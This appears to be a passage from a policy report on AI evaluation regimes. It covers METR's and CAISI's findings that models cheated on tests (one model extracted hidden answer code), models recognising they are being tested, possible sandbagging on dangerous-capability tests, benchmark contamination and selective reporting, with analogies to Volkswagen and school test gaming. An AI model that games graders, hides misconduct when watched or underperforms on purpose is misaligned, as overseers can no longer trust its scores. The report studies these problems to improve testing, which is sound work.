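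A regime could standardise test conditions by publishing a complete configuration file for each required test, specifying the prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts, internet rules and scoring method. Evaluators would run that file unchanged and report any deviation. Inspect could run such a file, but someone would first have to decide what goes in it.

### Cheating as a scoring problem

Some models raise their scores by breaking the rules of a test, and the evaluator has to decide how to count those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

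METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On its usual agent harness, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested.

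| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solving eight honestly, failing six and cheating on six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the tasks on which it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

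Each method depends on an assumption that may be wrong. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats exploiting a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and in Sol's case it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. This is why the upper end of the middle interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

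METR considers none of the three values robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the first would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the last would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If a rule had set a threshold at, say, 40 hours, there would have been no sound result to compare with it.

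The choice of method depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about models breaking out of restrictions would learn more from the cheating itself, since finding and using a loophole can take considerable skill. It makes sense to report the cheating rate alongside the score under each method, instead of a single combined number.

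Cheating was rarer in the tests reviewed in 2025 by CAISI, the American centre within NIST. CAISI divides the cases into two kinds. In "solution contamination", an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by finding it online. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the intended task. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the logs on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The true rates could be higher because the review may have missed cases. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

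The centre used AI models to read the transcripts, since a person couldn't read them all and spot checks could miss rare behaviour. It first told these reviewers to flag too much, and people then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions. Several AI reviewers read each transcript, and the centre gave them the intended solution so they could recognise a different one. People confirmed every case of successful cheating in the published figures.

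The centre then took its coding evaluations offline and limited cyber evaluations to approved websites and the installation of software packages. It also rewrote its instructions to make the rules clearer. Some of the earlier rules had been too strict. One banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would often download the program's source code to examine it. Such a ban can make a model look weaker than it would be in a real attack.

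These changes make later scores more trustworthy but less comparable with earlier ones. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A common procedure therefore has to specify the rules given to the model, how violations are found, and how they affect the score.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators usually look for this by searching transcripts, by hand or with another AI model, for remarks such as "this is a simulation". They find more if the developer gives them the tested model's private reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR.

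In the Network's third joint exercise, graders noticed at least two such cases (about 1%) among the larger agent's 156 English tasks and at least five (about 3%) among the smaller agent's. The institutes did not count cases in other languages. By June 2026, METR had reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate. The joint exercise used older models and simpler tasks, so these observations don't establish a trend.

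Any such count is a minimum, because it misses awareness that the model doesn't mention. NAAIMES describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research. One partial check is to run a more realistic version of the task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Other differences between the versions could also change the behaviour, so the two need to match closely in everything except the signs of a test.

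A record of safe behaviour proves less if the model knew it was being tested. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 tests without exceeding its authority. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of exceeding it is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 950 of the tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. If it recognised all of them and behaved well for that reason, the tests provide no upper limit. An evaluator who doesn't know how many tests the model recognised can't tell which case applies.

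Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. In the joint exercise, some agents carried out a harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. One generated a false identity for an official application and called the task an exercise. If a model treats the harm as fictional, a test can make it look more dangerous than it would be in real use.

The UK institute had the same difficulty with incidents that affected real systems. Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the institute could not yet tell whether the agents knew they were dealing with the real world or thought they were still in a fictional test. The institute is tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring while trying to keep the tests realistic. These aims partly conflict, because an agent may notice an unusually restricted environment.

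METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. But METR is concerned that if a later model shows much less cheating or concealment, it may have become safer or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

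A model may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capability, in which case a low score doesn't show that the ability is absent.

### One fixed procedure or best effort for each model

A fixed procedure gives every model the same prompts, tools and budget. An outsider can cheaply repeat it on a new model, but the score may fall far short of the model's ability, as Astra's did at low reasoning effort.

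Under a best-effort procedure, evaluators adapt the harness to each model until further work brings little improvement. This shows more fully what a determined user could achieve, but the score then depends partly on the evaluators' skill and how long they keep trying. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes the UK institute's work, says that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

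Best-effort testing can also hide differences between models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 32 points on the Standard harness, but with specially built harnesses both models come close to the maximum score, so the gap between them is small.

The two procedures may rank models differently. Suppose Model X scores 60% on the fixed procedure and 65% with best effort, while Model Y scores 40% and 90%. A buyer with no time to adapt the software might reasonably prefer X. For a government concerned about misuse, Y is the greater danger, since a capable attacker could adapt the software in the same way. A 70% threshold applied to the fixed-procedure scores would not flag Y.

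For tests of dangerous capabilities, a best-effort score should decide whether a duty applies. A developer has more reason to try hard on a benchmark it will advertise than on a test where a high score would delay a release. An outside evaluator should therefore make or repeat the best-effort attempt, with the developer's technical help and a stated minimum of time and computing power.

ARC Prize's policy is to list Standard and Provider Adapter scores on the same leaderboard, with each clearly labelled. The gap between them would be useful to a regulator. A small gap suggests that the fixed procedure already draws out most of what the evaluators know how to get from the model, while a large one, like Astra's, is a sign that the fixed score is a poor guide to what the model can do with better software.

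Reporting both fixed-procedure and best-effort results takes more work and money. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table for Astra cost about $358,500 in total, and a cyber test with long tasks and human review could cost far more. A common regime could limit this by starting with the fixed procedure and requiring a best-effort test when the result comes within a set distance of the threshold. According to AISI, the French institute similarly recommends that evaluators with few resources begin with light testing and go deeper if they see signs of something to find. The risk is that a model can score far below its best on the fixed procedure, as Astra did by 80 points. The set distance would therefore have to be large, and a regulator could also require best-effort tests of every company's most capable model.

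The rule would also have to stop people from choosing whichever score suits them. It could require every comparison to use the same kind of score for both models, and every best-effort score to appear next to the fixed one, with the budget and number of attempts stated. Where possible, evaluators should publish the score at several budgets, as the joint exercise did. Readers could then compare models at the same budget, even if the harnesses differ.

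## Contamination and selective reporting by developers

A developer can follow an agreed test procedure exactly and still publish a misleading score. Its model may have been trained on the test questions, or the developer may have tested many versions and published only the best result. Both become more tempting as more depends on the score.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the popular version in *The Leaderboard Illusion*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test score is a good guide to ability as long as ability is the main thing that raises it. When a high score brings customers or investment, developers also look for ways to raise it that are easier than improving the model.

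Three of these ways matter here, and Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Singh and colleagues studied, has examples of all three. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings.

A developer can select lucky results. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B on a leaderboard. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. A developer that could keep only the higher rating would have gained 17 points by luck.

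A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on data that resembles the test. In one experiment, researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data helped little with other tasks.

Finally, a developer can exploit the difference between what a test measures and what it is meant to measure. Arena's visitors vote for the answer they like better, which isn't always the more accurate one. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to people, but released a different version for download. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

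### How models come to know the questions

Contamination is often unintentional. Developers train models on text from the web, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching such text, gives several reasons test questions appear there. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web. In other cases, quizzes copy a benchmark's questions, or papers and blogs print them as examples.

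Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use a broader definition and distinguish five things that can give a model the answer:

- the question itself, in any wording
- the source of the question, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test
- the outcome, when a test asks for a prediction and the model has already read what happened
- the pattern, when the questions are new but follow a template the model knows well
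- the test run, when a model finds the answer while taking the test

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. But developers of closed models don't disclose that data, and a filter that compares wording can miss a rephrased question. Researchers therefore often have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains CoDeC, a method of detecting contamination that compares a model's confidence in a test item with and without extra examples. The examples usually make a model more confident about unfamiliar text but can disrupt its recall of memorised text, so a fall in confidence suggests memorisation. The method needs the probabilities the model gives to each token, which most companies that sell access to a model online don't provide. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026)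 proposes asking the same question in separate sessions, on the theory that a model repeats a memorised solution but varies one it works out. This needs no special access, but a model would also give the same answer every time to an easy problem with one obvious solution.

Signs that a model was trained on a particular text can be weak. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which it was hard to distinguish text a model had trained on from text it had not. Testing the model on new, similar questions gives more useful evidence, because it shows how much the score depends on the original questions.

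### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from AI. The team then ran leading models on both sets.

A lower score on the new set would be weak evidence of contamination if its problems were harder, so Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared the difficulty of the two sets for people. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

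Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised part of the test. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

The frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

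### Evidence on current models

Recent evidence of contamination comes from base models, which developers later train to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then prevented them from stopping after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

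The study counted a question as recited only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% and 0.8%. Word-for-word recitation on ERNIE's scale is hard to explain unless the tests were in the training data, though this doesn't show that anyone put them there on purpose.

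The study then recalculated each model's score with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. But this method assumes that ERNIE would have failed every recited question if it hadn't memorised it. The published figures imply that on GSM8K it correctly answered about 92% of the questions it recited and about 86% of the rest. It may have memorised some of the rest too, so only fresh questions could show its real ability. The results give good reason to doubt that ERNIE ranks first, but don't show that it ranks last.

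Finished models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated two earlier studies of coding agents, one of which had slightly changed 89 familiar tasks and updated the tests to match. In the repeat, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, so these drops are weaker evidence than a comparison like GSM1k's, which used people to check difficulty.

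The other study looked for knowledge of hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An automated judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the previous version, Kimi K3. A single case is weak evidence, because a model could infer the usual vocal ranges from general musical knowledge. The original study provides stronger evidence, because the newer model kept following a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

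*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using partly because of contamination, by giving them only a problem's ID and fragments of its description. Every model showed what the study calls clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems. That count seems to include cases in which a model named the right file, which it could do without having seen the benchmark. According to research cited by *Cross-Context Verification*, models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time elsewhere. More worryingly, every model in the 2026 study recalled details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the problems.

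Other checks have found less evidence of contamination. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a set of Korean exam questions, gave three frontier models the first 35% of the text of long questions and found no strong sign that they had memorised the rest. But the models usually made no real attempt to continue the text, so the test could easily have missed memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found them too different to be copies. It also notes that Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excludes the suspect ones from its main scores.

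Researchers are still uncertain how much contamination raises a frontier model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added a mathematics test to training data and found that a single copy had a measurable effect. But its largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Selective reporting can raise a score even if no model has seen the questions. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate board for image models. Google had 10 private versions on the main board in early 2025, and academic laboratories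 had none.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of how much testing several versions raises the best rating. A summary of its simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and they put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model rated 11 points above its opponent should win about 52% of votes, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

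LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical Aya models overlapped. This is correct, but it supports the paper's main argument, because a developer that picks the best of several results benefits from this kind of chance variation. LMArena's better argument is that the effect of luck on the score fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It also says that testing helps companies find the version people like most. If the versions really differ, the part of the gain that comes from that difference is genuine.

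Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors had entered models from their own company, Cohere, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

Willison quotes the operators' first reply, that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. This stops a company from attaching one model's score to another, but the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

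### The best of 27

The size of the effect on an ordinary benchmark is easy to calculate. Suppose a company has 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests them on 300 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above the truth:

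2.0 × 2.3 ≈ 4.6 points

The company would therefore expect to publish a score of about 84.6%. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 80.5% to 88.7%, which excludes the true rate.

Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the expected gain. If r is the correlation between their errors, the gain becomes 4.6 × √(1 − r). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use correlations of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.71 as illustrations, which would give gains of about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 points. They calculate that 27 related versions raise the lead needed for a convincing result as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

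Many published leads are too small to be statistically convincing, even before any correction for hidden versions. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 gaps they examined between neighbouring models from different providers on another leaderboard.

### When a firm wants a low score

A company wants a high score on a capability leaderboard, but it has reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous capability, where a high score can bring new duties or delay a release. A company gaming such a test would therefore use each method to lower its score rather than raise it.

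| Way of gaming | To get a high score | To get a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting lucky results | Publish the best of several versions | File the worst of several versions |
| Training towards the test | Train on the questions or similar ones | Train the model to fail or refuse such questions |
| Exploiting the gap between test and aim | Improve the answer's style without improving its content | Weaken the model in the tested format and leave the ability intact elsewhere |

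Suppose a rule sets a threshold at 50%, and a company has 27 versions that each have a true rate of 54%, measured with an independent standard error of 2.3 points. The company can expect the lowest score to be about 49.4%, just under the threshold.

A search for memorised answers would not detect a model trained to fail, and some corrections for contamination would help a company that wants a low score. If a model scores 60% on a dangerous-capability test and an evaluator marks a quarter of the questions wrong because the model can recite the answers, its score could fall to 35%, although it can still give those answers to an attacker. On such a test, the evaluator should report recited answers separately and still count them in the score.

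Evaluators can detect both kinds of gaming by testing a model on new questions and checking whether its score falls or rises. The score will fall if the model memorised the old questions. It may rise if the developer trained the model to fail the old questions, unless that training also taught it to fail similar ones.

### Held-out tests and NIST's AITE programme

Hiding the test questions also makes it harder to train a model to fail them. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations supply its AITE programme with original datasets that nobody else can access.

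NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests.

| Subject | Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | A basic skill needed to control quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | A basic skill needed to check differences between human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

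NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It posts the results of all submitted systems, naming the organisation behind each one, so a company can't quietly withdraw a bad result as it could on Arena. According to the road map, NIST will also provide measures of uncertainty. A company can still test many versions on similar questions of its own and submit only the best. But luck on those questions won't carry over to NIST's, so any remaining advantage should reflect a real difference.

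The programme launched with results from one example model and will accept only a few more models and tests in the first of its four phases. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks.

Held-out tests also have drawbacks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, so they trusted companies not to train on the problems and kept a few extra ones aside in case the others leaked. Running the model on the tester's own computers avoids the risk of a leak, but the developer then has to hand over the model, its most valuable asset. NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive government material that isn't classified. Secure computers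 and staff also cost money, and a queue for testing could delay a release.

Keeping test questions secret protects only the questions themselves. Angulo and colleagues note that a model may still have been trained on the source material, learned the outcome, been trained on questions with the same pattern, or found the answer during the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even a restricted benchmark can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output.

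### Fresh questions for each round

A testing body can write new questions for every round so that a leak affects only one round, but this takes a lot of work. Scale AI's writers drafted 2,108 school arithmetic problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k. Questions on virology or cyberattacks also need experts, who are scarce. Each new set has to be as hard as the last, or the scores won't be comparable.

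Software can produce questions more cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three guessed the missing wording much less often for the generated questions than for older benchmarks. They still guessed some of it, perhaps because the generated questions followed recognisable patterns. A developer could train a model on those patterns without seeing the questions.

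### Advance registration and disclosure of all runs

Under advance registration, a developer records its plan before it sees any results. For a dangerous-capability test, the plan would name the exact model version, the benchmark, the harness, the number of runs, the scoring method and the score that triggers a duty. Readers would then notice if the developer chose among versions, runs or scoring methods after seeing the results.

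Registering a test in advance takes little paperwork but reduces flexibility somewhat. Evaluators often find a broken tool or a bad prompt only once they have started, so the rules must let them change the plan and explain why. More seriously, a company can run a public test privately, look at the result and only then register the test. Registration is much more reliable with a held-out test, because the body that keeps the questions knows about every run.

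Disclosing every run directly addresses selective reporting. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently, including those for private versions, and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Yang and Chen propose that each company tell leaderboards how many versions it considered and how it fixed that list before seeing any scores. They note that the number proves nothing unless someone can verify it.

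Companies have fair reasons to object to publishing every result. Results from unreleased models can reveal their plans to competitors, and a company that must publish its poor results may test less, which would be bad for safety. A regulator could instead receive the full list of results in confidence and publish only the number of runs and the range of scores. It could also let the company choose which version to submit, then retest that version on new questions. The second score would not be inflated by any luck that led the company to choose that version, but the retest would require a second set of questions.

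### Errors in a secret test

Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Epoch had kept most of the FrontierMath questions private and had reviewed a sample, but the audit found that 42% of the questions needed correction or removal. GSM1k's makers had a second group solve every problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This step and a final quality check removed about a third of the drafts. But both groups worked for the same project and could have shared a misunderstanding that an outsider would have noticed.

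AITE allows part of this inspection because NIST publishes a plan for each test. Researchers can criticise the task and the scoring method, but they can't check whether a particular image is mislabelled.

A testing body could let independent experts inspect a random sample of its questions under a duty of secrecy. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty question. The inspectors should have no ties to the developers and should publish the error rate they find. They need to choose the sample themselves, since the testing body might otherwise show them its best questions.

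The body can also release old questions once it has replaced them. The GSM1k paper included a commitment to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. To prove that it hasn't altered the questions in the meantime, a testing body can publish a digital fingerprint of the file at the start. This short code would change if anyone edited a single character. Once the questions were released, outsiders could check them and recalculate the scores, but by then a faulty test might already have delayed a harmless model or cleared a dangerous one. For some biological and cyber tests, even the old questions would be too dangerous to publish, so confidential inspection would be the only check.

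## What happened when other industries' tests became compliance targets

Carmakers, schools and banks have all had to meet official targets that depend on a test or a model. Researchers have since checked the results against a separate measure and found that, in each industry, the official figures came to look better than the reality, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

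The United States limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful exhaust gas, a car may emit. Manufacturers show that a model complies by running it through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

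Two official checks missed this for years: manufacturers' tests of cars already in use, and the agency's laboratory tests of a few dozen cars a year. The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, which had commissioned West Virginia University researchers to measure the emissions of two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road. Their results led federal and Californian regulators to investigate and demand an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* gives the US total as roughly 482,000 cars.

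That same month, the agency told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for such software. Such tests make cheating harder because manufacturers can't easily program a car to recognise test conditions they don't know.

### Fuel use in Europe

A gap between test results and real-world performance can also grow without illegal software. In 2009 the European Union adopted binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The official figures came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. The ICCT compared them with records of cars' fuel use on the road.

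ICCT (2016) found that new cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by roughly 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015. The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. Some gap is normal, since traffic, driving style and a car's equipment all affect fuel use (*Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*). But these factors would have had to change a great deal in 14 years to explain a fourfold increase. Carmakers had a strong reason to exploit the flexibility in the test, because each gram they saved in the laboratory counted towards the legal limit.

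By 2017 the gap had stabilised at 39%, according to ICCT's analysis of data on about 1.3 million cars. Official emissions had fallen 30% since 2001, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding each year's gap to the official figure shows that real emissions fell only by roughly a tenth, from about 185 to 165 grams. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* concludes that the gap cancelled two-thirds of the official improvement.

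The EU introduced a new laboratory test in September 2017, first for new types of car and a year later for all new cars. ICCT expected it to roughly halve the gap between official and real emissions, because it is closer to real driving. Even if that forecast was right, official figures would still have been well below real emissions. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that ICCT's Peter Mock warned that the new test had its own loopholes, which could let the gap grow again, and called for road tests of fuel use and CO2. The road tests the EU introduced that year set limits for nitrogen oxides and particles, but not for CO2. The new laboratory test also explains little of the levelling off in the gap in 2017, since most cars sold that year had been tested under the old procedure.

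The gap grew much less in the United States. In a statement reproduced in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, the ICCT's Uwe Tietge credits this to independent tests of cars already on the road. Yet American checks missed Volkswagen's software. A laboratory check can catch a manufacturer that submits an unusually efficient car for approval, but Volkswagen's cars performed well in any laboratory that ran the standard test.

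### Kentucky's school test

In the 1990s, Kentucky held its schools responsible for their results on a state test called KIRIS. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, schools that improved could earn cash rewards, and those that did badly faced sanctions as severe as a state takeover. The test relied mainly on written answers, with only a few multiple-choice questions. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, rated the programme among the best in the country.

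In 1997 Kentucky officials announced test score gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, according to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997). But *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) had already found that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

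RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, then examined how far the gains reflected real learning by comparing KIRIS with other tests. One was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Kentucky's schools earned no rewards for their NAEP results, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it. If the KIRIS gains were real, NAEP scores should have risen by a similar amount. Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that KIRIS produced some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature.

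Koretz blames predictability for inflated scores. If teachers can guess the content, format or scoring of next year's test, they can spend less time on whatever is unlikely to appear. Scores then rise faster than learning, even if every question is a good one.

In most states the gap was probably smaller. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states between 2003 and 2005, in which gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They also point out that the two tests may cover different material, so part of the difference could be real progress that NAEP doesn't measure.

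Critics questioned Kentucky's reading gains between 1994 and 1998 on NAEP, the independent test, because some pupils with disabilities had not taken it. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher then looked at how similar pupils had done on the state's own reading test and concluded that the NAEP gains were as large as first reported. So at least some of Kentucky's progress was real. The dispute also shows that a second measure needs firm rules about who or what it covers.

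The reforms that followed are harder to assess than the problem. A 1998 review recommended changes that would have made teachers wait at least two years for the promised money (Education Week, 1998). Some educators feared that this would damage the programme's credibility. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) proposed less predictable tests, attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and a greater role for professional judgement. He acknowledged that these ideas went beyond what was well established and would need rigorous evaluation.

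### Cheating in Chicago

Some teachers went further than test preparation and changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) developed a way to detect this cheating from the Iowa Test results of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven. They looked for classes with both an unexpected jump or fall in scores, such as a large gain that disappeared the next year, and a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same series of answers to hard questions. A good teacher can produce a large gain, and a class can share a misunderstanding, but a class is much less likely to show both signs without cheating.

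Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They warn in particular about "bright line rules", under which a small difference in a score can have large consequences.

In spring 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, which let Jacob and Levitt test their method. They report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in classrooms where the method had flagged likely cheating. A fall alone would have been weak evidence, because a class that did unusually well through luck would probably do worse the second time. But classes with equally large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random, so luck can't explain the difference.

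### Banks' own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the traditional approach, a German bank that made an unsecured loan of €100 to a company usually needed €8 of capital, however risky the company was. International rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks instead base the requirement on their own models, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs. At an estimated default risk of 0.38%, the same loan needs about €5.20.

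Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened to the loans. They used the German central bank's credit register for 2008 to 2012, which included 45 large banks that had adopted the new approach. For loans whose capital depended on the models, the banks predicted that 1.8% would default in the following year, but 2.6% did.

The financial crisis does not seem to fully explain this, although a model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one. The models that determined capital underestimated defaults in every year of the study, including the recovery. For loans still under the traditional approach, where their estimates did not affect the capital requirement, the same banks predicted a default rate of 2.6% and the actual rate was 2.2%.

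Behn and colleagues then took companies that borrowed from several of these banks and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default in the same year. The estimates were 22–29% lower where a lower estimate would reduce the bank's capital requirement.

The largest errors were in the loans banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimated risk saves the most capital. The table divides the loans into four equal groups by the risk the bank reported.

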